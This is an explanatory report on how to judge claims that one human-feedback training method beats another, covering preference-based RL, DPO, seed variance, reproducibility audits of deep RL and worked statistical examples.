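# Statistical rigor in claims that one human feedback method beats another

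## How human feedback methods work and how they are compared

Human feedback methods train AI systems on people's judgments, usually choices between two behaviours or two answers. Researchers use them when nobody can write down a good numerical goal. It is hard to find a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. In preference-based reinforcement learning (preference-based RL), a simulated agent or a robot learns from choices between two short clips of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from choices between two answers.

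Papers that introduce a new human feedback method usually report that it beats an older one. The evidence is often a handful of training runs per method, and their scores vary by chance. Judging whether the difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated takes both statistics and an understanding of how the methods work, because the methods determine where the random variation comes from and how large it can be.

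### Learning a reward from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning a program, the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, nowadays a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Preference-based RL removes the reward and puts a teacher in its place. Most later work follows the design of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which runs as a loop:

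1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them to a teacher in pairs.
3. The teacher marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them.
4. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the teacher's choices.
5. A standard RL algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output, as if that output were the true reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

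Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and choices, which are not. The Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips and r̂(o, a) for the reward that the model assigns to taking action a after observation o. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

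Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 2. The formula gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%, that the teacher prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the teacher's answer. The loss here is 0.31 if the teacher chose the first clip and 1.31 if the teacher chose the second (own calculation). For a tie, the loss is the average of the two.

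The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding five points to a reward model's output at every time step leaves its predictions unchanged for clips of equal length. Learned rewards therefore have no natural zero, and comparing two methods by how much learned reward their agents collect would be meaningless. Instead, researchers usually pick tasks with a known true reward, hide it from the agent, and use it to score the result. They can also use the hidden reward to build a simulated teacher, a program that answers the queries in place of a person.

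Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels to train agents that nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Each of their curves for simulated teachers averages five runs, but each curve for human labels shows a single run. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human labels did much better than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues plausibly attribute this to their instructions, which asked people to favour a robot that stood upright, but with one run nobody can tell how much of the gap was luck.

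### PEBBLE

The second reference point, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), keeps the loop but aims to reduce the number of labels. An untrained agent moves at random, so a teacher can convey little by choosing between two clips of its behaviour. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without a teacher, in which the agent earns an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This gives the teacher varied behaviour to compare when the first queries come.

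PEBBLE's other large change is that it reuses old experience. The reward model keeps changing during training, so the rewards stored with that experience become outdated. The 2017 design avoided this problem by using RL algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, which wastes earlier experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. It also normally picks the pairs about which the reward model is least certain, whereas the earlier design picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

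On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with a budget of 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, built on the PPO algorithm, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Each curve is the mean of ten runs. PEBBLE is still a standard baseline. *PB²* (2025), which proposes training a population of agents to explore more widely, includes it among four baselines and uses label budgets as small as 4 to 20 on simple navigation tasks.

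### The language-model versions

With language models, people compare answers instead of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of the model's outputs, and then used RL to make the model produce answers with high predicted reward. The RL step usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and the RL. Its derivation starts from the same goal, which is to maximize reward minus a drift penalty of strength β. The best possible policy π for that goal has a known form, and rearranging it expresses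 the reward of an answer y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so that extra term cancels for two answers to the same prompt. This leaves a loss on the preference pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: $$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$ If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied chance of the observed preference is only 53% (own calculation). Both methods are in current use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists imitation training, DPO and RL as the typical stages of a modern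 recipe, whereas *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses RL against a reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward applies to the model's own fresh answers and not to a fixed set of pairs.

### Three claims

A claim that method B beats method A needs different evidence depending on whether it means that B scores higher with the same number of labels, reaches the same score with fewer labels, or produces answers that judges prefer more often.

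The simplest way to compare methods is by their scores at a fixed label budget. *PAWS* (2026), for instance, compares methods on ten robotic manipulation tasks and four locomotion tasks, with 50 preferences and again with 500. A difference in score at one budget may not hold at another.

A claim that a method needs fewer labels is about the horizontal gap, or label saving. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) make both kinds of claim in one paragraph of *SURF*. SURF adds unlabelled clips to reward learning and uses the reward model's own confident predictions as their labels. When a robot arm had to open a window, SURF with 400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 labels was far behind. They then state that PEBBLE needs 2,500 labels, about six times as many, for comparable performance. The 2,500 figure comes from the earlier PEBBLE paper, not from side-by-side runs.

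The same gain in score can correspond to very different savings in labels. For example, an old method might score 70 with 400 labels while a new one scores 72 with the same number. If the old method needs 800 labels to reach 72, the new one reduces the labels needed by a factor of 2. If the old method instead reaches 90 with 800 labels, a straight line between its two points puts it at 72 with 440 labels, and the saving is a factor of 1.1 (own calculation).

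Language models have no hidden true reward to measure against, so researchers usually compare methods by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one answer to another. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that DPO's summaries beat summaries written by people about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These are different measurements, since two methods can have similar win rates against a third text and still differ clearly when compared directly. Win rate also does not measure how much better the preferred answer is.

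### Where chance enters

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and a training run is one complete, independent training. Two runs of the same method with different seeds can produce very different results, partly for reasons common to all reinforcement learning. The neural networks begin with random weights, and the agent explores partly at random, so no two agents have the same experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the initial weights to nature and the experience to nurture.

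It is unsettled which source of chance affects scores more. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied one source at a time and held the others fixed. Random initial weights produced the largest spread in scores, but an outlier caused much of it, and the difference from random exploration was not statistically significant. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents that shared initial weights and first experience but were otherwise independent. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Their main experiment had 40 runs on each of five simulated control tasks, and on some tasks much of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Fixing only the initial weights therefore probably leaves much of the noise in place, while fixing every source of chance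 just repeats the same run.

Human feedback adds two more sources of variation. One is the choice of queries, because a different draw of candidate clips gives a different reward model. A few hundred labels cover only a tiny share of the agent's behaviour, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that pairs of clips that look informative for the reward model may do little for the policy currently learning from it.

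The other source of variation between runs is the teacher. People make slips, disagree with each other and work at uneven speed. Christiano and colleagues trace irregular progress on one task to a contractor who departed from the labelling schedule. One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the wrong answer with probability 10%. The share of wrong answers from this teacher varies more between runs when there are fewer labels. Its standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points with 1,400 labels and 4.2 points with 50, so with 50 labels one run may train on two wrong labels and another on eight (own calculation).

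All of this is training noise, the variation in final score between runs of the same method. There is also evaluation noise, because a trained agent's score varies between test episodes and a test has a finite number of them. Bjorck and colleagues tested each agent on ten episodes and found that this noise was small compared with the differences between runs. Adding test episodes takes little compute, but it does not reduce training noise.

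### Why chance can compound

In preference-based reinforcement learning (RL), an unlucky start can change the reward itself, because the policy generates the clips from which the reward is learned. In ordinary RL, the reward is fixed. Suppose two preference-based runs are meant to teach a simulated robot to move forward, but they end up with different rewards because of chance early behavior. In one, the robot happens to lurch forward by falling, the teacher prefers the fall to standing still, and the reward model learns to rate falling highly. The robot then falls more often, so most later clips show falls. In the other, the robot happens to shuffle forward, and the teacher uses the remaining labels to refine a walk.

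McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, give evidence that a learned reward can depend heavily on the training history of the one policy it was learned with. On a running task, they varied how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labels the same. They made ten runs for each setting, froze each learned reward, and used it to train five new agents from scratch. Longer training between rounds improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. With longer training, the labelled clips overwhelmingly showed good running, and the authors suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about the clumsy behaviour with which every new agent begins.

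That experiment does not measure how much the feedback loop adds to the spread of final scores. The loop can also correct earlier mistakes, since a teacher who keeps answering can rate the falling robot lower later on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start of training, results were poor, and on the video game Pong some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They also report that training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, with similar mean performance. Compounding therefore seems to be a real risk whose size depends on the task and on how the label budget is spread over training.

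For language models, the feedback often depends less on the policy being trained. DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and *Rufus-Air* uses an existing reward model whose training did not involve its own policy. Results still vary between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model by RL with two different reward objectives, three runs each, and measured how far the model's actions depended on its written reasoning. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, so a single run of each could have put either objective ahead. Neither reward came from human preferences, but the same problem applies when comparing human feedback methods.

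### Ten scores

The statistical terms are easiest to learn from a small example. Two imaginary methods, A and B, have the same label budget, and each is trained five times, with a different seed each time. The scores are invented success rates in per cent, and all calculations based on them are this report's own.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
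| A | 62 | 70 | 44 | 66 | 58 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 78 | 56 | 72 | 80 | 64 | 70 | 10 |

The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. For A, the distances from the mean are 2, 10, −16, 6 and −2, and their squares add up to 400. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 100, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 10. More runs do not systematically shrink the standard deviation, because it describes the method's training noise.

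The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, does shrink as runs are added. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 10/√5, or 4.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With five runs, it extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, so A's true mean plausibly lies anywhere from 48 to 72. This multiplier is valid if scores roughly follow a bell curve, which may not be the case when a run fails outright.

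Papers use the same ± sign for standard deviations, standard errors and confidence intervals. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the mean ± one standard deviation over five seeds, *PAWS* reports ± two standard errors, and Ouyang and colleagues use 95% confidence intervals. The same results for Method A would appear as 60 ± 10 in the first style, 60 ± 9 in the second and 60 ± 12 in the third.

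B's mean score is 10 points higher. The standard error of this difference combines those of both means, √(4.5² + 4.5²), or 6.3, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.6 to 24.6. The interval includes zero, so these ten runs are compatible with B being anywhere from slightly worse to much better. The effect size is the true difference between the methods, in points or divided by the standard deviation between runs. The estimate here is 10 points, or 1.0 standard deviations, which would be a substantial improvement if it were real.

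A false positive is a declared difference between methods that are equally good. Anyone who declares a winner whenever the 95% interval excludes zero will make this error in about one in twenty comparisons of such methods. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference, and power is the probability of detecting one. If B is truly 10 points better and the true standard deviation is 10, an experiment with five runs per method has a power of only 29%, so about seven in ten such experiments would end without a winner. With a standard deviation near 10, the interval excludes zero only when the observed difference is larger than about 14.6 points, so the experiments that do detect B's advantage will usually exaggerate it by almost half or more.

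## What audits of deep reinforcement learning found

Deep reinforcement learning (RL) is RL with neural networks. From 2017 on, several research groups audited it. They retrained well-known algorithms many times and checked whether the usual ways of comparing them gave consistent results. None of these audits involved human feedback, but they are relevant because preference-based RL includes an ordinary RL step, and the audits examined the algorithms researchers use for that step, or similar ones.

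### One algorithm, two curves

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, studied two algorithms that many papers used as baselines. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older relative of SAC, reuses stored experience. The tasks used two simulated robots, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. After tuning the settings, they trained TRPO ten times, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. On Half-Cheetah, the two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

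A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the runs and gives a p-value, the probability that two equally good methods would show a difference at least that large. With results averaged over the whole of training, the test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper it gave p = 0.18, which is no clear difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports the same t and p values for Half-Cheetah, and the two papers share three authors, so both results almost certainly come from one experiment.

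Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published curves show one of them. If the test is accurate, a p-value as low as 0.0016 should occur in about one of every 600 splits (own calculations). Either this split was a rare one or the test is inaccurate for data of this kind, and one split is not enough to tell which.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) first compare DDPG with itself on Half-Cheetah, using the same code and settings and five seeds on each side. The p-value is 0.031, and a 95% bootstrap interval, which comes from redrawing the runs with replacement many times, puts the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. Five runs of DDPG averaged about 3,500 points in another of their experiments on this task. By the usual standard, these results would show that one algorithm was better than the other. The paper then estimates how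 often such errors happen.

Colas and colleagues tested whether such false positives really occur in only one comparison out of twenty. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG and tested for a difference between them. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Five runs represent the range of possible outcomes poorly, so the interval tends to be too narrow. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, had a lower false positive rate, but it was still somewhat above 5%, perhaps because the scores seemed to cluster around two values instead of one. These results come from one algorithm on one task, so 10% is a rough figure. If it holds more widely, a paper that compares two equally good methods on eight tasks has a 57% chance of finding at least one false winner, compared with 34% if the rate were 5%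 (own calculation, treating the tasks as independent).

### Differences that more runs do not remove

Comparisons can mislead for reasons other than chance, such as differences in how a baseline is implemented. Researchers often write their own version of a baseline or download somebody else's. Henderson and colleagues ran three codebases for TRPO and three for DDPG, with the same main settings. The scores below are average returns (total reward per episode) over five runs after two million steps, ± one standard error.

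| Algorithm | Codebase | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code (2015) | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab (2016) | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | rllab (2016) | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus (2016) | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |

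On Half-Cheetah, the original TRPO code beat the OpenAI Baselines version by 1,734 points, about six times the standard error of the difference (own calculation), so luck with seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. On Hopper, the two scored about the same. The choice of code can even change which algorithm looks better. On Half-Cheetah, the original TRPO scored slightly higher than DDPG from rllab, but DDPG from OpenAI Baselines scored more than twice as much as any version of TRPO. Extra runs would not solve this problem, because they would only make a researcher more confident in a difference caused by the code.

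Settings can matter as much. PPO averaged 2,201 on Half-Cheetah when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Islam and colleagues found a published TRPO baseline of 1,914 on the same task, but their own tuned TRPO reached 3,576 with about half as many episodes. A new method that scored 2,500 would therefore beat the published baseline but lose clearly to the tuned one. Rankings also depend on the task. When Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms, DDPG had the highest average on Half-Cheetah and the lowest on Hopper.

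PPO itself shows how hard it is to identify the source of an improvement. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on design choices in algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the distribution of actions before any training. The paper also cites earlier work that attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to code-level improvements rather than to the idea that distinguishes the two algorithms.

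### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much a paper's headline number would change if someone repeated the whole study. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which an agent may practise for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers on it had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game, 13,000 runs in all (own calculation).

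Researchers usually summarize results on this benchmark with a median. They rescale the scores so that 0 means random play and 1 means an average human, average each game over the runs, and take the median of the 26 averages. To imitate a small study, Agarwal and colleagues drew a few of their 100 runs at random, calculated the median, and repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied so much that some published rankings could easily be wrong. For instance, published figures put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better.

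Medians from a few runs are also biased, so averaging the results of many such studies would still give the wrong value. In an invented benchmark of three games, an agent always scores 0.2 on the first game and 0.4 on the second, and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability on the third. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.4. In a study with one run, the median is 0.2 when the third score is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1, so the expected median is 0.30. With five runs it is still only 0.36 (own calculation). Other patterns of scores bias the median upward.

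For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. This bias was more than a third of SPR's average improvement over DrQ, a rival algorithm, which was 0.08. Subtracting one algorithm's median from another's does not cancel the bias, because its size and direction depend on the algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians on this benchmark of 26 Atari games takes closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 that many researchers had assumed would be plenty. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median reliably took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean, which they recommend instead of the median, needs fewer runs. Few groups have the computing power for 100 runs on larger benchmarks,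 since just five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games, with the standard amount of training, take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

The published result for the fifth algorithm, CURL, was based on 20 runs, more than for any of the other four, but its ranking was still wrong. Researchers usually average an agent's scores at the end of training, but CURL's published scores used the maximum over several evaluations. Those scores put CURL ahead of DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published figure. Their experiment strongly supports DER as the better algorithm.

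Reporting the maximum of several noisy evaluations inflates an agent's score. Suppose an agent has stopped improving, its true score is 60, and each evaluation has a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten evaluations will be about 68 on average (own calculation). Reporting only the best runs also inflates the score. Henderson and colleagues note that papers quite often report only their top few runs, and Islam and colleagues found code for picking the best seed in well-known codebases. If runs have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a researcher who trains ten and reports the best five can expect a mean of about 67 (own calculation). Both gains are close to the 10-point difference between the imaginary methods A and B, even though the method hasn't improved in either case.

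### The spread of scores in 2026

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) published the newest large set of repeated runs in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each algorithm 100 times per task: PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 (which plan ahead with a learned model of the task) on 48 of those, and the game-playing algorithms DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games. That makes 22,400 runs (own calculation), excluding the modified versions of the algorithms they also tested.

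They measure spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 runs, as a percentage of the task's score range. Scores on the 48 shared control tasks can range from 0 to 1,000, so a spread of 25% means that the two percentiles are 250 points apart. The table gives averages for the last part of training.

| Algorithm | Tasks averaged | Spread, 5th to 95th percentile (%) | Standard deviation (%) |
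|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 control tasks | 33.4 | 13.3 |
| SAC | 21 control tasks | 25.3 | 8.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 control tasks | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| TD-MPC | 21 control tasks | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 23.6 | 7.8 |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 20.8 | 6.6 |

The control averages leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 even in its 95th-percentile run. Runs that all fail look very consistent, so including those tasks would have made the algorithms seem more reliable than they are. For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood also trained ordinary image-recognition networks 100 times each, and the spread never exceeded 5%.

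Scores departed significantly from a bell curve in about two-thirds of the combinations of algorithm and task, according to a standard test. When PPO was used to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed and scored near zero, more than one standard deviation from the mean. A small experiment on such a task may include no failures or several, so its average depends heavily on how many runs happen to fail.

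Small experiments can also look precise by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents must limit unsafe behavior while earning reward, includes learning curves for 3 and for 20 seeds. With 3 seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and did not show how the methods ranked. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3 because the first three runs happened to score similarly and the next 17 varied more. Even when scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time (own calculation).

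The audits do not agree on a general cause of the variation. Tanaka and Mahmood list possible causes from earlier work, including network design, settings, randomness in the task or in learning, and hardware, but their experiments do not separate them. Bjorck and colleagues traced a cause for a DDPG-type agent that learns from camera images. The agent uses a function to squeeze its raw outputs to between −1 and 1. If the raw outputs grow very large, the squeezed actions stick at the ends of the range, where the function is nearly flat. This leaves almost no slope for training to follow, so the agent stops learning. All their runs of a walking task seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped. Keeping the features in the last hidden layer at a fixed length, together with other fixes, reduced the average standard deviation by more than a factor of three across 21 tasks.

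Tanaka and Mahmood tried the same normalization and a second kind on PPO and SAC, with otherwise default settings. The spread narrowed for PPO but mostly stayed the same or grew for SAC. Bjorck and colleagues are therefore probably right that much of the variation in their agent was avoidable, but their remedy does not carry over to SAC.

Some differences between methods are clear even when scores vary widely between runs. Averaged over the five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run scored 61% of the range late in training, and DQN's 95th-percentile run scored 32%. Comparing one run of each would nearly always have ranked Rainbow above DQN. Such comparisons are least reliable when the improvement is about as large as the training noise or smaller.

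### What carries over to preference-based RL

Preference-based RL inherits most of these problems through its RL step, which is SAC in PEBBLE and PPO in PrefPPO, the reimplementation of the 2017 method. Even a perfect reward model would not remove the training noise of those algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood measured a standard deviation of 8.5% of the score range for SAC. If two methods built on SAC each have that standard deviation, a comparison with five runs per method needs an observed difference of about 12 percentage points before the 95% interval excludes zero. With their standard deviation for PPO, two methods built on PPO would need a difference of about 19 points (own calculations, which assume normally distributed scores and average over tasks that differ widely).

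The problem with codebases applies only partly to human feedback methods. Many newer methods, such as SURF, add a component to PEBBLE, and running both versions in the same code removes most of the problem. It affects comparisons of PEBBLE with PrefPPO more. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every setting separately for each task and gave both methods the same pre-training and the same rule for choosing queries, which answers two of the auditors' complaints. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, but the two methods still use different RL algorithms and start from different public code, so the gap does not isolate how well each uses human feedback.

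The main weakness in applying these audits to preference-based RL is that they all used a fixed reward, whereas the reward in PEBBLE keeps changing during training. Query selection and teacher errors add variation that audits of ordinary RL could not detect, and Lee and colleagues found that both PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did poorly when the simulated teacher made mistakes. Preference-based RL is therefore likely to be noisier than the audited algorithms, but this is not certain, because a learned reward can guide an agent more smoothly than the true one, and PEBBLE's early exploration might prevent some failed runs. The figures for SAC and PPO are a reasonable first guess at the noise in preference-based RL, but not a lower limit.

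Only repeated runs of the preference-based methods themselves could replace that guess, and there appears to be no dedicated reproducibility audit of preference-based RL. *B-Pref* comes closest, but it is a benchmark and does not check whether published rankings can be reproduced. The blog post *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes an independent reproduction of the work by Christiano and colleagues. The reproduction's code page, *learning from human preferences*, lists three milestones: moving a dot to the middle of a simple environment and playing Pong, both with synthetic preferences, and keeping alongside other cars in the driving game Enduro with human preferences. The reproduction is good evidence that the method works in somebody else's code, but it does not compare the method with a rival.

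There is direct evidence that the lesson about code holds for language models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces an early OpenAI system for summarizing posts, and cites subtle implementation details that affect training stability as one reason outsiders had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF. The numbers on training noise apply less well to language models. Tanaka and Mahmood say their measure suits these models poorly because each run is too expensive to repeat a hundred times. DPO may be less noisy than RL, since it trains on a fixed set of examples as image classifiers do, but a small spread among image classifiers is weak evidence for that.

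## Choosing tasks, teachers and baselines that can reveal a difference

More training runs make a comparison more precise, but they don't help if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a simulated robot hops equally well whether it learned from a carefully trained reward model or from a reward of zero at every step. A thousand runs on that task would not show which of two methods learns the better reward. Researchers therefore need to choose the tasks and the teacher, and decide how to treat the older method, before they decide how many runs to make.

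### Tasks on which the reward matters

In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without acting in its environment. In the preference-based version, a teacher compares clips from the dataset, a reward model trained on these comparisons assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline RL algorithm trains a policy on the labelled dataset. Most papers on this approach have tested it on a public collection called D4RL, according to *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024).

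Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether training on these datasets requires a reward at all. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward, trained a policy as usual, and measured its true return. The table shows nine of their 17 datasets. "Random" data come from an agent that acts at random, "medium" data from a partly trained agent, and "expert" data from a well-trained one. Each score averages three runs of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm.

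| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward everywhere | True reward | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D, medium size | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3 |
| Traffic merging, random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7 |
| Half-Cheetah, random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5 |
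| Half-Cheetah, expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0 |

The three uninformative alternatives are the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy. The loss is the gap between the true-reward score and the best of their scores, divided by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst of their scores. For the U-shaped maze this gives (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. If an uninformative alternative beats the true reward, the loss is zero.

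Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a loss of about 20% or more, which left five of the 17. Two of the five are doubtful. Half-Cheetah with random data only just reaches the cut-off. The other is a kitchen task with the same printed scores as a kitchen task they rejected, so its selection depends on digits lost in rounding.

Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing preference queries. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, the learned rewards scored between 94 and 103 on Half-Cheetah with medium data. A zero reward scores 95 on this task, so an agent can reach that range without any labels. In the U-shaped maze, a zero reward scores 10 and the learned rewards scored between 61 and 94, so a difference between the ways of choosing queries could show up there (own calculations for the zero rewards).

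### Why a wrong reward can work

AWR's formula explains part of the result. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return expected from that state and β is a setting. If β is 1, an action whose return was 2 points higher than expected gets a weight of 7.4 (own calculation). If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1. AWR then just copies the data (behavioural cloning), and copying an expert should give good behaviour without a reward. But the Half-Cheetah expert result is weak evidence for this. AWR scored only 468 there with the true reward, against 4,096 on medium data, so it seems to have learned badly from the expert data whichever reward it had.

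A robot can even learn something from a constant reward, if that reward is not zero. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so a positive reward at every step favours robots that stay up longer. This probably explains why the average reward scored 129.8 on random Hopper data and the zero reward only 29.1. This is a particular problem for preference-based methods, because learned rewards have no natural zero. A reward model that happens to produce mostly positive numbers will encourage the robot to stay upright, whatever the labels were.

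Imitation cannot be the full explanation, because some agents trained on a wrong reward do much better than the behavior in their training data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five offline algorithms on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. Episodes in the medium Hopper data lasted 457 steps on average. The ATAC algorithm kept the robot going for 998 steps out of a possible 1,000 when trained on the negative reward, compared with 808 when trained on the true reward.

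They attribute this to pessimism. A dataset does not show what would happen after an unfamiliar action, so offline algorithms are built to treat such actions as bad. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar situations for a long time, which they call a survival instinct. In the Hopper data, this means not falling over, and long episodes also tend to have high true returns. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if the data have the right bias. Roughly, this means that policies which stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one.

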